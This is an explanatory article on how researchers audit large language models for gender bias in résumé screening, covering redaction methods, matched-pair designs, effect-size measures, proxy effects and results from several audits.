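# Gender-neutral candidate profiles and the preference for women in hiring decisions by large language models

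## What a gender-neutral profile is and how hiring bias is measured

A gender-neutral candidate profile is a job application with the explicit signs of the applicant's gender removed or replaced with neutral ones. These signs are first names, pronouns, titles such as Mr or Ms, and gender fields on a form. Applications now often go first to a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can score applications, choose between candidates or write an assessment. Employers who hide gender from an LLM generally expect its decisions to be neutral.

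Researchers disagree about whether gender-neutral profiles remove gender bias from hiring decisions by large language models. When gender is visible, many recent models somewhat favor women. Hiding the name should end this preference if the name causes it. If something else in the application is the cause, the preference will remain, and hiding the name might even expose a gap that the name had been masking. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers meant by "neutral" and what they measured.

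### How a language model screens applicants

The employer, or a software vendor working for it, sends the model a prompt containing a job description, one or more applications and an instruction about what to return. In the simplest setup, the model judges each application alone. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer with one word, yes or no, whether the candidate should advance to a phone screen. In other setups, the model gives a numerical rating. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models rate Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10 on role relevance, experience, cultural fit and overall merit. An employer can turn such ratings into a shortlist by inviting everyone above a cut-off, in which case a one-point difference affects the outcome only for candidates near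 the cut-off.

A study can also show a model several candidates at once. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs and asked which candidate was better qualified. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank résumés in groups of five, with one for each race, or in pairs, with one for each gender.

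Rozado argues for showing a model two CVs at once because a bias may stay hidden when the model rates them one at a time and appear when it has to choose. This is plausible, since two good accountants may both earn an 8, and the tie would hide any preference between them. But a model that sees no difference between two candidates must still pick one, and its choice may have nothing to do with gender. Rozado's models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5 percent of the time, which is position bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026), an audit of sociocultural cues in anonymized résumés, attributes an apparent selection-rate ratio of 0.39 (one group chosen at 39 percent of the other's rate) to position and format rather than genuine bias. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, preferred separate scores for a more practical reason, which is that models often refuse to choose between demographic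 groups but almost never refuse to score a résumé.

### Three practices under one name

People use "gender-neutral" for redaction, for neutral substitutes and for a neutrality instruction. The table shows what each does to the same short application.

| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Original | Laura Bennett (she/her). Accountant, six years at a freight company. She leads a team of four. Captain of a local netball club. |
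| Redaction | Name withheld. Accountant, six years at a freight company. Leads a team of four. Captain of a local netball club. |
| Neutral substitutes | Taylor Bennett (they/them). Accountant, six years at a freight company. They lead a team of four. Captain of a local netball club. |
| Neutrality instruction | Disregard the candidate's name and gender. Laura Bennett (she/her). Accountant, six years at a freight company. She leads a team of four. Captain of a local netball club. |

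The netball club remains in every row. Most netball players are women, so the line is a proxy cue, meaning content from which a reader can guess gender, other than a name, pronoun, title or gender field.

Redaction deletes or masks explicit gender cues before the model reads the profile, usually with software. The résumé parser in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) masks personal information and converts every résumé to a standard format. Hoffstedde and colleagues ran their prompts through an OpenAI privacy filter that replaced each name with a placeholder. Redaction can also be incomplete. In one experiment in the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), the researchers deleted the gender field but kept the gendered first names, so the models could still infer gender.

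The neutral labels that replace names can themselves affect hiring decisions. Rozado replaced names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", at first labeling every man A and every woman B. Several models showed label bias, meaning that they favored the letter A regardless of which candidate had it. With the labels assigned this way, that bias was indistinguishable from a preference for men, so Rozado ran the test again with the letters alternating between the sexes.

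Unisex names avoid the use of letters as labels, but they usually come with pronouns. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) took the 25 most gender-neutral names in US Census data and followed each with she/her, he/him or they/them. They analysed the they/them versions as non-binary applicants, and a model may read them that way too. A they/them profile therefore doesn't reveal whether the applicant is a man or a woman, but it may signal that the applicant is non-binary, which makes it a poor substitute for a profile with no gender information.

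A neutrality instruction changes the prompt but not the application. Hoffstedde and colleagues asked their models, in Japanese, to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" and not to infer gender from the name. This method is attractive to employers because it requires only one extra paragraph in the prompt and no access to the model's inner workings. However, the profile in the table's last row is not strictly neutral, because it still contains the gender cue. Only an experiment can show whether the model's output still depends on that cue.

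### The matched pair

To find out whether gender changes a hiring decision, a researcher needs a matched pair, which is two applications that differ only in the gender they signal. Economists and sociologists sent matched pairs to human employers long before researchers tested language models with them.

The best-known experiment, on race, is Bertrand and Mullainathan's (2004) *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, which built on a method used earlier mainly in the United Kingdom. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, usually four per advertisement. They randomly assigned the résumés distinctively White or distinctively African American names, which they took from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked by asking people in Chicago what race each name suggested. Résumés with White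 names received calls or e-mails inviting the applicant to an interview 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African American names.

The alternative method at the time sent trained actors to real interviews, but no two actors are alike, and the actors knew what the study was for. Using fictitious applicants on paper avoided both problems, though Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that it had limitations. The method measures callbacks, not job offers or wages. Some employers may not notice a name or may not associate it with a race. A name can also signal more than the trait under study, such as social class, a possibility Bertrand and Mullainathan examined at length.

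LLM audits use the same design, and this last worry applies to them too, so Wang and colleagues avoided names. They had people remove anything that revealed gender from 300 real résumés, then made three versions of each: one with the line "Gender: Female", one with "Gender: Male" and one with neither. The version without a gender line makes it possible to distinguish a bonus for women from a penalty for men. If the female version scores 8, the neutral version 8 and the male version 7, the model has penalised the man and given the woman no bonus.

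Researchers can send a model the same résumé twice under different names, because a model with a cleared context has no record of the earlier request. Hoffstedde and colleagues could therefore submit one work history as Haruto Sato's and again as Honoka Sato's, and compare the scores directly. An employer would notice the duplicate, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and assigned the names at random so that differences between the résumés would average out.

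Some audits vary more than explicit gender cues such as names. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave their female and male versions the same work history, education and skills but different adjectives, such as "empathetic" for a woman and "decisive" for a man. Real applications may well differ in this way, but a gap between the two versions could come from the name or from the adjective. On 300 of the résumés, the researchers therefore paired the male name, title and pronouns with the female-coded wording, and the reverse. This separates the direct effect, the part of a gap that explicit cues cause, from the proxy effect, the part that other content causes.

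When two matched applications differ only in the name, removing it leaves two identical documents, so no true gender gap is possible. Hoffstedde and colleagues make this point about their own redacted pairs and treat any remaining difference as noise. About 17 percent of these identical pairs still received unequal scores, although the researchers had set the models to be as repeatable as possible. Finding no gap after redaction in such a design confirms that the name carried the gender signal in that experiment, but it does not show how redaction would affect applications that real women and men wrote.

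### Putting numbers on a preference

The gender gap is the women's average outcome minus the men's, so a positive figure means a preference for women. Gao and colleagues subtract the women's average from the men's, so their signs need reversing for comparison with other results. The outcome measured depends on the task.

When a model picks between two candidates, the usual measure is the share of women selected. Suppose a model sees 100 pairs, each pair twice with the names exchanged between the CVs, and picks the woman in 114 of the 200 decisions. The share is 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for a model with no preference, and the gender gap is 57 minus 43, or 14 percentage points. Exchanging the names keeps position bias from skewing the share, because a model that always picks the first candidate will pick the woman once and the man once from each pair. A model could reach 57 percent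 while favoring women in only a small part of its decisions, for example by choosing at random in 86 percent of them and picking the woman in the other 14 percent.

When a model scores candidates, researchers measure bias as the gap between the scores it gives the same résumés under women's and men's names. Suppose a model gives five résumés 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 under women's names, and 7, 6, 7, 5 and 7 under men's names. Four résumés score the same either way and the third scores one point higher under a woman's name, so the average gap is 0.2 points in favor of women.

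Whether 0.2 points is a lot depends on how widely scores vary, so researchers often divide the gap by a standard deviation, a measure of spread, to get a standardized effect size. They do not all divide by the same one. Cohen's d uses the spread of the scores themselves, which in the example is about 1.02, and gives 0.20. The measure d_z uses the spread of the differences within pairs, here about 0.45, and gives 0.45. The data are the same and the second figure is more than twice the first. By a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium, so a careless reader could put one result under two headings. Hoffstedde and colleagues report d_z, and their overall gap of 0.162 points on the ten-point scale came to 0.219. Keita and colleagues warn that d_z also depends on how much a model's answers wander from one request to the next, and for that reason they compare models in dollars and percent.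 For shares there is a further relative, Cohen's h, which compares two proportions after an arcsine transformation:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

With shares of 0.57 and 0.43, h is about 0.28.

For yes-or-no decisions, the measure is the percentage-point gap between women's and men's interview rates. If a model reads 1,000 matched pairs and advances 300 of the women and 280 of the men, the rates are 30 and 28 percent and the gap is 2 percentage points. It is also true that women advance 7 percent more often, which sounds larger. Similarly, the 3.20-point gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found was a 50 percent advantage, because callback rates were low.

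All the information in such a comparison sits in the pairs where the two decisions differ. If the model advanced only the woman in 30 pairs and only the man in 10, the remaining 960 pairs cancel out and the gap is (30 − 10)/1,000, the same 2 points. Gao and colleagues test these discordant pairs with McNemar's statistic, which asks how often a split so uneven would turn up if the model had no preference:

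χ² = (|30 − 10| − 1)² / (30 + 10) ≈ 9.0

Chance alone would produce a value that large about three times in a thousand.

### Equal treatment and equal shares

Every measure so far, applied to matched pairs, tests whether the model treats identical applications differently according to gender. An employer with a real pool of applicants may instead want to know whether the model selects women and men at equal rates. Real women and men do not submit identical applications. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, found a significant amount of gendered information in 709,000 résumés from IT firms.

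In a hypothetical pool of 100 women and 100 men with the same experience, 60 of the men and 40 of the women write that they "led" a project, and the rest write that they "helped to run" one. A model that selects only those who wrote "led" for interview will invite 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women, a gap of −20 percentage points. Changing the name on any application would not change the model's decision, so a matched-pair audit would report a gap of zero. Conversely, a model that gave applications with women's names a bonus of the right size could invite women and men at the same rate, but it would fail the matched-pair test.

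Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, draw a closely related distinction between direct and total discrimination. Direct discrimination is different treatment because of group membership when the rest of the application is the same. Total discrimination is any disparity between equally qualified people, including disparities that arise because unfair treatment elsewhere affected their applications. In one experiment, they asked hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés: White names with the work experience typical of White applicants, Black names with that same experience, and Black names with the more limited experience that earlier discrimination would have left them. The managers rated the first two sets about equally and the third about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first. An audit using only matched pairs would have covered only the first two sets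 and found almost no difference.

Unequal shares can arise without unfairness, because the women in a given pool may be better qualified, or the men may be. Bohren and colleagues insist that a researcher say what "equally qualified" means before measuring anything, and the answer is partly a judgment about which differences an employer may reward. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) make such a judgment in *PopResume*. They generated 60,800 résumés whose mix of gender, education, experience, names and places follows US population statistics. They divide the total effect of gender on a score into a direct path, a path through education and work experience, and a path through proxies (names and addresses). Because qualifications and proxies can influence each other, the size of each part depends on which one the analyst changes first, so they average over both orders. They class the first name as a proxy,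 but it is an explicit gender cue in the sense used above, so its share of the gap belongs with the direct effect.

Suppose that in a pool of real candidates, 24 percent of women and 20 percent of men get interviews. If names and pronouns account for 3 points of the 4-point gap, qualifications for half a point and proxy cues for the other half, then removing every name and pronoun would leave women 1 point ahead.

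## What theory predicts when gender is removed

Fairness through unawareness is the idea that a system cannot discriminate on information it never receives. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use a protected attribute, such as gender, in making decisions. Any system without a gender field meets this definition for gender, whatever it decides. Companies have used this as a defense. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes married couples who noticed that the Apple Card gave each wife a much lower credit limit than her husband. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, answered that it did not base decisions on factors like gender.

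The standard objection to removing an attribute is that other features reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call unawareness ineffective because of "redundant encodings", or ways of predicting the attribute from the other features. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) had already made this objection to "fairness through blindness", adding that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognized it.

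Bias usually enters hiring systems through past decisions. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) argues that a system that learns from an employer's records can inherit the employer's prejudices without anyone intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges. A system trained on those rejections may learn to reject the same graduates even if the data has no gender field. Proxies are harder to deal with when they also predict something the employer cares about. Evolv, a company that sold hiring software, found that commuting distance was among the best predictors of staff turnover, but dropped it because distance can track race where housing is segregated. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious rule for how strongly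 a useful predictor must correlate with a protected trait such as race before an employer should give it up.

Removing gender from an older system meant training it on data without a gender column. But an employer that redacts applications for a large language model changes only the model's input, and the model has already learned from enormous amounts of text in which gender is everywhere. Anthis and colleagues conclude that unawareness in this original sense is impossible for such models. In their view, cleaning the training text would not solve the problem, because deleting every trace of a personal attribute makes sentences ungrammatical or meaningless.

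A survey, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), offers a version that suits these models better. It requires the output to be the same with and without the group cue:

M(X; θ) = M(X∖A; θ)

Here X is the input, A the cue and θ the model's parameters. This condition is a property of the model, so redaction cannot satisfy it, and a researcher has to run the model on both versions to check it. A model that satisfies the condition for names and pronouns has no direct effect of gender, but it may still respond to the netball club.

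### When redaction leaves two identical texts

Theory gives a definite answer in one case, when redaction makes a matched pair identical. The model then assigns the same probability of "yes" to both applications, so the expected gender gap is zero, however biased the model is. In the experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues, removing the name eliminated nearly all of the preference for women.

Any gap that remains in such a test has another source, such as noise or the candidates' labels and order. Models usually pick their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, and even at temperature zero the output is only nearly deterministic. Repeating the test shrinks the noise toward zero, but not the effects of labels and order, which push the same way each time. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) measured the effect of order in *Fragile preferences*. When GPT-4o-mini,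 a small OpenAI model, compared a woman's résumé with a man's, it selected the woman 54.8 percent of the time, but it selected the candidate in its favored position 92.8 percent of the time. A researcher who always put the woman's redacted résumé in that position would see a large preference for women even between two identical documents, an error that swapping the order would expose.

Neutral names can mislead, as Rozado's letters did when every man was A and every woman B. Yin and colleagues picked two men's names to avoid racial and ethnic associations, but found that Claude 3 Haiku still chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons.

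### Direct and proxy effects in a real pool

Real women and men do not write identical applications, so the zero no longer follows. Take a pool in which the women and men are equally qualified, and let D be the direct effect and P the proxy effect, both as differences in selection rate. Then:

gap with gender visible = D + P

gap with gender hidden = P

Redaction removes D and leaves P. How the gap changes depends on the signs and sizes of D and P, as three invented cases show.

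If D = −0.10 and P = +0.04, the model marks down women's names by 10 percentage points, but women's applications gain 4 points because they contain more of something it rewards, perhaps descriptions of teamwork. Men therefore lead by 6 points when names are visible, and women lead by 4 when names are hidden. Hiding gender reverses the preference, even though the 4-point effect is present in both cases.

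Now let D = +0.16 and P = +0.04, so that names and text both favor women. Removing the names shrinks the preference for women by four-fifths, from 20 points to 4.

If instead D = +0.16 and P = −0.05, women lead by 11 points when the model sees names, and men lead by 5 points when the names are removed. A negative P is realistic. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested anonymized résumés for jobs in Singapore and found that models favored hobbies, activities and languages associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

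Kusner and colleagues give an older example in which hiding an attribute creates a gap. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In the simplest version, with A = 1 for members of the group and U for aggressiveness, the taste for red is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U, so Y = X − A. A formula that uses both race and color adds a unit for the red car and subtracts one for the group, so the group pays no more on average. Here D = −1 and P = +1. If the insurer refits the formula without race, nothing offsets the charge for color, and the group pays more on average even though its members cause no more accidents than anyone else.

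Opposite effects also appear in the general theory. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) splits the difference between two groups into a direct part, an indirect part that runs through things the attribute influences, and a "spurious" part that arises because something else is related to both the attribute and the outcome. P combines the last two. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives an example in which the direct effect counts against women by one-sixth and the spurious effect favors them by the same amount. In real data on loan decisions, *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) reports a direct effect of 3 percent and a spurious effect of about 1.7 percent in the opposite direction. An auditor who looks only at the overall gap can miss both effects. An employer may also find some paths acceptable and others not, so *Reconciling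 Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) requires the effect to be zero only along paths that business necessity does not justify.

Writing the gap as D + P assumes that the two effects add, so that the rest of the application has the same effect whether or not the model can see the name. This may be false, since a netball captaincy might make no difference under a woman's name but stand out under a man's. Both effects are also hard to detect if the model already selects almost everyone. Keita and colleagues used a crossed design, pairing male names with female-coded text and the reverse, which can test whether the effects of name and text add while both are visible. Testing whether the text has the same effect without the name also requires redacted copies of both texts.

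### When the model guesses

The effects may not add, because a model that cannot see a name may infer gender from the remaining text and treat the candidate accordingly. Part of D then remains after redaction, and a short calculation gives the amount.

Suppose the model raises the selection rate by D for anyone it takes to be a woman. It guesses correctly with probability a, and equally often for both sexes. A woman receives the adjustment when the guess is right, so women gain aD on average. A man receives it when the guess is wrong, so men gain (1 − a)D. The remaining gap is the difference:

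aD − (1 − a)D = D(2a − 1)

Redaction removes all of D when the model guesses gender no better than a coin toss (a = 0.5) and none of it when the model always guesses correctly (a = 1). With a = 0.81 and D = 0.16, the remaining gap is 0.16 × 0.62, or about 0.10. Hiding the name therefore removes less than half of the direct effect, even though the model guesses wrong for about one candidate in five.

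Adding this leftover to P changes all three invented cases:

| D | P | Gender visible | Gender hidden, no guessing | Gender hidden, guesses 81 percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| +0.16 | +0.04 | +0.20 | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| +0.16 | −0.05 | +0.11 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

In the top and bottom rows, redaction reverses the preference only if the model does not guess the candidates' gender. If it does guess, men stay slightly ahead in the top row and women stay slightly ahead in the bottom row.

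The accuracy in the formula is the average of the shares of women and of men the model classifies correctly, which can differ greatly from the share of all candidates it gets right. In a pool that is 90 percent men, a model that classifies everyone as a man is right 90 percent of the time, yet it treats both sexes alike and leaves no gap. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring proxy strength with AUC. For gender, AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random woman as more likely to be female than it rates a random man.

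The formula also assumes that the model treats its guess as certain. If the model is 81 percent sure and makes only 81 percent of the adjustment, the remaining gap in a pool with equal numbers of women and men falls to D(2a − 1)², or about 0.06 in the example. A model may also be able to infer gender without using it. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026), classifiers recovered gender from neutralized German résumés with accuracies from 0.67 to 0.88. The paper warns that this is a precondition for biased decisions but does not prove that they occur. So D(2a − 1) is best read as the gap to expect if the model acts fully on its guesses.

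Guessing gender also gives the adjustment to the wrong people. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) shows this with an invented hiring dataset in which women tend to have longer hair and employers have hired men at a higher rate. A method that couldn't see any candidate's gender nearly equalized the hiring rates of men and women by preferring long-haired candidates to short-haired ones with considerably more experience, and some of the best-qualified women lost out.

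Employers who have hidden gender face a related problem when they check their results. Because they have no record of who is a woman, they may guess each applicant's gender and compare the guessed groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that equality between guessed groups does not guarantee equality between the real ones. For example, suppose there are four kinds of application, 100 of each, and women wrote 95, 65, 35 and 5 percent of them respectively. The employer guesses "woman" for the first two kinds and "man" for the other two. If a model selects everyone in the first and third kinds, it selects half of each guessed group, but 130 of the 200 women and 70 of the 200 men.

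### Three meanings of a shift toward women

The claim that neutral profiles shift bias toward women could mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. A preference for women may persist after gender is removed, models may treat a neutral application more like a woman's than a man's, or removing gender may turn a preference for men into one for women.

To show survival, a researcher has to run the same pool of real applications with and without the explicit gender cues and find women ahead both times, after allowing for qualifications. Matched pairs that become identical once the cues are removed cannot show it. The study must also be large. If the true rates after redaction are 32 percent for women and 28 percent for men, detecting the difference four times in five, at the usual 5 percent significance level, takes about 2,000 applicants of each sex. A study with 200 of each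 would usually find no significant difference, and that result would be little evidence about P. Strictly, survival is not a shift, because it requires only that women stay ahead. A lead that fell from 20 points to 4 would count as survival, even though most employers would consider the fall progress.

The claim about resemblance requires three versions of one application. If the woman's version scores 8.0, the neutral one 7.9 and the man's 7.5, the neutral version sits four-fifths of the way from the man's score to the woman's:

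(7.9 − 7.5) / (8.0 − 7.5) = 0.8

A value above 0.5 means the redacted application's score is closer to the woman's than to the man's. This can happen even when there is no preference for women among redacted applications. If the employer redacts every application in the example, women's scores fall from 8.0 to 7.9, men's rise from 7.5 to 7.9, and the gap closes. The closeness to the woman's score matters more when only some applicants conceal their gender, because a man who does so would gain an advantage over men who do not.

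It is also hard to make a résumé gender-neutral without changing anything else. Tan and colleagues deleted the whole section on languages and interests, reasoning that almost any hobby suggests something about a person, so their neutral résumés were also shorter. A control version with an irrelevant line of similar length would help separate the effect of neutrality from that of length. They/them pronouns introduce a third identity. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked models how qualified the candidates were, the they/them versions generally scored higher than both the women's and the men's. A score outside the range between women and men cannot show which of the two a neutral profile resembles.

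A reversal toward women means that, in the same pool, men lead when gender is visible and women lead when it is hidden, with both leads too large to be due to chance. This is possible only if the name itself counts against women. If D is positive and men still lead with the names visible, P must be negative and larger in size than D, so hiding the names can only put men further ahead. Guessing does not change this, because it restores at most all of D. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of thirteen models that significantly favored men. Most of the later models favored women, possibly because of over-correction in training, and for those models any reversal would be toward men.

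## Audits in which the model can see the candidate's gender

The potential benefit of redaction depends on how large the direct effect of gender is and whom it favors. Most audits find a small preference for women when a model can see the candidate's gender and scores a complete application. The results vary more when the researcher asks about pay, changes the job, or gives the model no application.

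### Scores for complete applications

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included a résumé and recorded answers to interview questions. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They gave the model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and had it summarize the candidate's strengths and weaknesses and then give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

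The eight models in this first version rated women moderately higher than men. By 2025 Gaebler and colleagues had extended the test to eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and still found a slight preference for women. If the district had hired everyone at or above a given rating, the hiring rates of the groups they compared would have differed by a few percentage points, with the largest difference at the strictest cutoff.

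Gaebler and colleagues then varied the set-up, using only GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt, dropped the written summary, left out the interview, added a reminder of US anti-discrimination guidelines, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The model still favored women in every variation, so the preference did not depend on one phrase or one school district. But every application was for teaching, a job that many people associate with women.

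They also ran the original applications, without changing anyone's gender. GPT-3.5 gave its top rating to women more often than to men, but it gave both groups a rating of 4 or more at nearly the same rate. Removing names and pronouns changed these results little. With only 801 applicants, though, a direct effect of a few percentage points could go undetected.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample. GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. The researchers drew each candidate's work history, education and skills at random from real-world distributions instead of building matched pairs. Like Bertrand and Mullainathan, they then assigned names at random, here to signal both gender and race.

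Women scored 0.45 points higher than men on average, but the gap was 0.22 points among White candidates and 0.68 among Black candidates. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If Black men had scored the same as White men, the average gap would have been 0.30 points, so about a third of the apparent preference for women came from a penalty for Black men. Removing the names from these résumés would help Black men most and hurt Black women most.

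A difference of half a point out of 100 matters for candidates near a cutoff. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of the candidates would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than comparable White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

In 2025 An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and estimated differences in hiring probability of roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. All five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men below White men, according to the researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). The evidence for a penalty against Black men is less consistent than the evidence for a preference for women. Gaebler and colleagues generally found higher ratings for Black candidates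 than for White ones, whereas Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports a simulation in which some résumé-retrieval systems discriminated most against Black men.

### One model and six jobs in Mexico

An audit of a single occupation cannot show whether a preference for women extends to jobs done mostly by men. *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) therefore covers six jobs. For each job, GPT-4o read 2,350 invented Mexican CVs in groups of ten and scored each CV from 1 to 10, with decimals allowed. The researchers then switched every candidate's first name and stated gender, shuffled the CVs into new groups and ran the model again.

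The table gives the women's score minus the men's for the same CVs, first for those that originally had a woman's name and then for those that originally had a man's. The last column gives the share of women among the top 2 percent of CVs in the first round.

| Job | CVs first labeled female | CVs first labeled male | Average gap | Women in top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school teacher | +0.298 | +0.245 | +0.27 | 59.6% |
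| Nurse | +0.255 | +0.253 | +0.25 | 74.5% |
| Cleaning supervisor | +0.171 | +0.117 | +0.14 | 66.0% |
| Chief financial officer | +0.106 | +0.073 | +0.09 | 59.6% |
| Software developer | +0.059 | +0.094 | +0.08 | 48.9% |
| Truck driver | −0.151 | +0.066 | −0.04 | 46.8% |

Women scored higher than men in five of the six jobs, including two that men dominate. Cruz and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-4o penalized women in software development, but in their own results women scored higher than men for that job. Women's lead was about three times as large for nurses and teachers as for financial officers and developers, so the model seems to combine a general preference for women with a stereotype about who does which job.

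The truck driver results are odd because both women's and men's CVs scored higher after the switch. A general rise in scores between the two rounds would produce this. Averaging the two columns cancels such a rise and leaves men ahead by only 0.04 points, which is weak evidence of a real preference for men.

Cruz and colleagues emphasize that women made up about 60 percent of the top 2 percent of CVs for chief financial officer, or about 28 of 47. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. For nurses, women held about 35 of the 47 places, which is very unlikely to be chance. An instruction to judge candidates only on merit shrank the gaps in some jobs but left systematic differences in several.

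### Choosing between two titles

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal to ask six models which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview, without giving the models any applications. The models were mid-sized, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and open, meaning anyone can download them. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most of the models favor men, especially for higher-wage jobs.

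The first part of this conclusion is hard to reconcile with their results. With the original prompts, three models chose the man more often and three chose the woman. The researchers also reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms.", which changed some results completely. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the woman, excluding refusals.

| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
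|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Ministral | 1.4 | 99.9 | 50.6 |
| Granite-3.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3 | 73.2 | 99.5 | 86.4 |
| Gemma-2 | 87.3 | 99.2 | 93.3 |

Ministral's choice depended almost entirely on word order, so it looks like the model most biased against women in the first column and most biased toward them in the second. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 favored men on average across both orders, while Granite-3.1, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 favored women.

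The evidence on higher-wage jobs is stronger. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's decision threshold until the model chose the woman for half of the advertisements, then compared the advertised pay. For five of the six models, the jobs that went to women paid less than those that went to men. The difference was about 9 percent for Llama-3.1 and Granite-3.1, and more than 50 percent for Ministral. For the sixth model, Llama-3, the jobs that went to women paid about 16 percent more.

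The kind of work explains much of this. Llama-3.1 chose the woman for 31 percent of construction and extraction jobs but for 50 percent of jobs in personal care and service. Without the threshold adjustment, the jobs for which it chose women paid about 3 percent less than those for which it chose men. This gap vanished when the researchers compared similar jobs within the same occupation and state. A model can therefore choose women and men in equal numbers and still tend to choose women for lower-paid jobs.

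### Why the audits disagree

The age of the models can't explain why the audits disagree. An and colleagues began with GPT-3.5 and Cruz and colleagues used GPT-4o, and in the thirteen-model audit by Gao and colleagues, only GPT-3.5-turbo favored men. These differences are consistent with an effect of age, but An and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues both found a preference for women in GPT-3.5. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a similar conflict between two résumé-screening audits of a single version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither.

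Model size explains even less of the variation. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's six models are all about the same size, yet the share of women they chose ranged from 18 to 93 percent. Tan and colleagues found no clear link between bias and the number of parameters, but their résumés had no names, so the effect of an explicit gender cue could relate to size differently.

Forcing a model to choose between candidates can create a preference that is absent from its scores. *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* tested this with male and female nurses who had equivalent qualifications. The models selected "Candidate A" in every forced choice, even though they had given both nurses the same suitability score in 99 percent of cases. The design combined the label, order and answer format, so it is unclear which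 of them caused the result. Something similar probably happened with Ministral, but it did not happen with Qwen2.5, which chose men about four times in five regardless of which title came first.

Tan and colleagues also tested both formats and found that average disparities between demographic groups were almost the same when models compared candidates (0.065) and when they scored them for a shortlist (0.063). Their experiment used proxy cues, so it doesn't show how the format changes the effect of a visible name. Still, it gives no reason to think that forced choices systematically favor men.

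The missing CV is a more promising explanation for Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's extreme results. A model that reads only a job advertisement and two titles can base its choice only on gender, so a weak stereotype or a small change to the prompt can decide it. When the researchers told Llama-3.1 to adopt a disagreeable personality, it chose the woman 11 percent of the time, and when they told it to be highly open to experience, it chose her 95 percent of the time. Choices were much more even in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, where the model read CVs, but that was a different model. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi did not test their own six models with CVs, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

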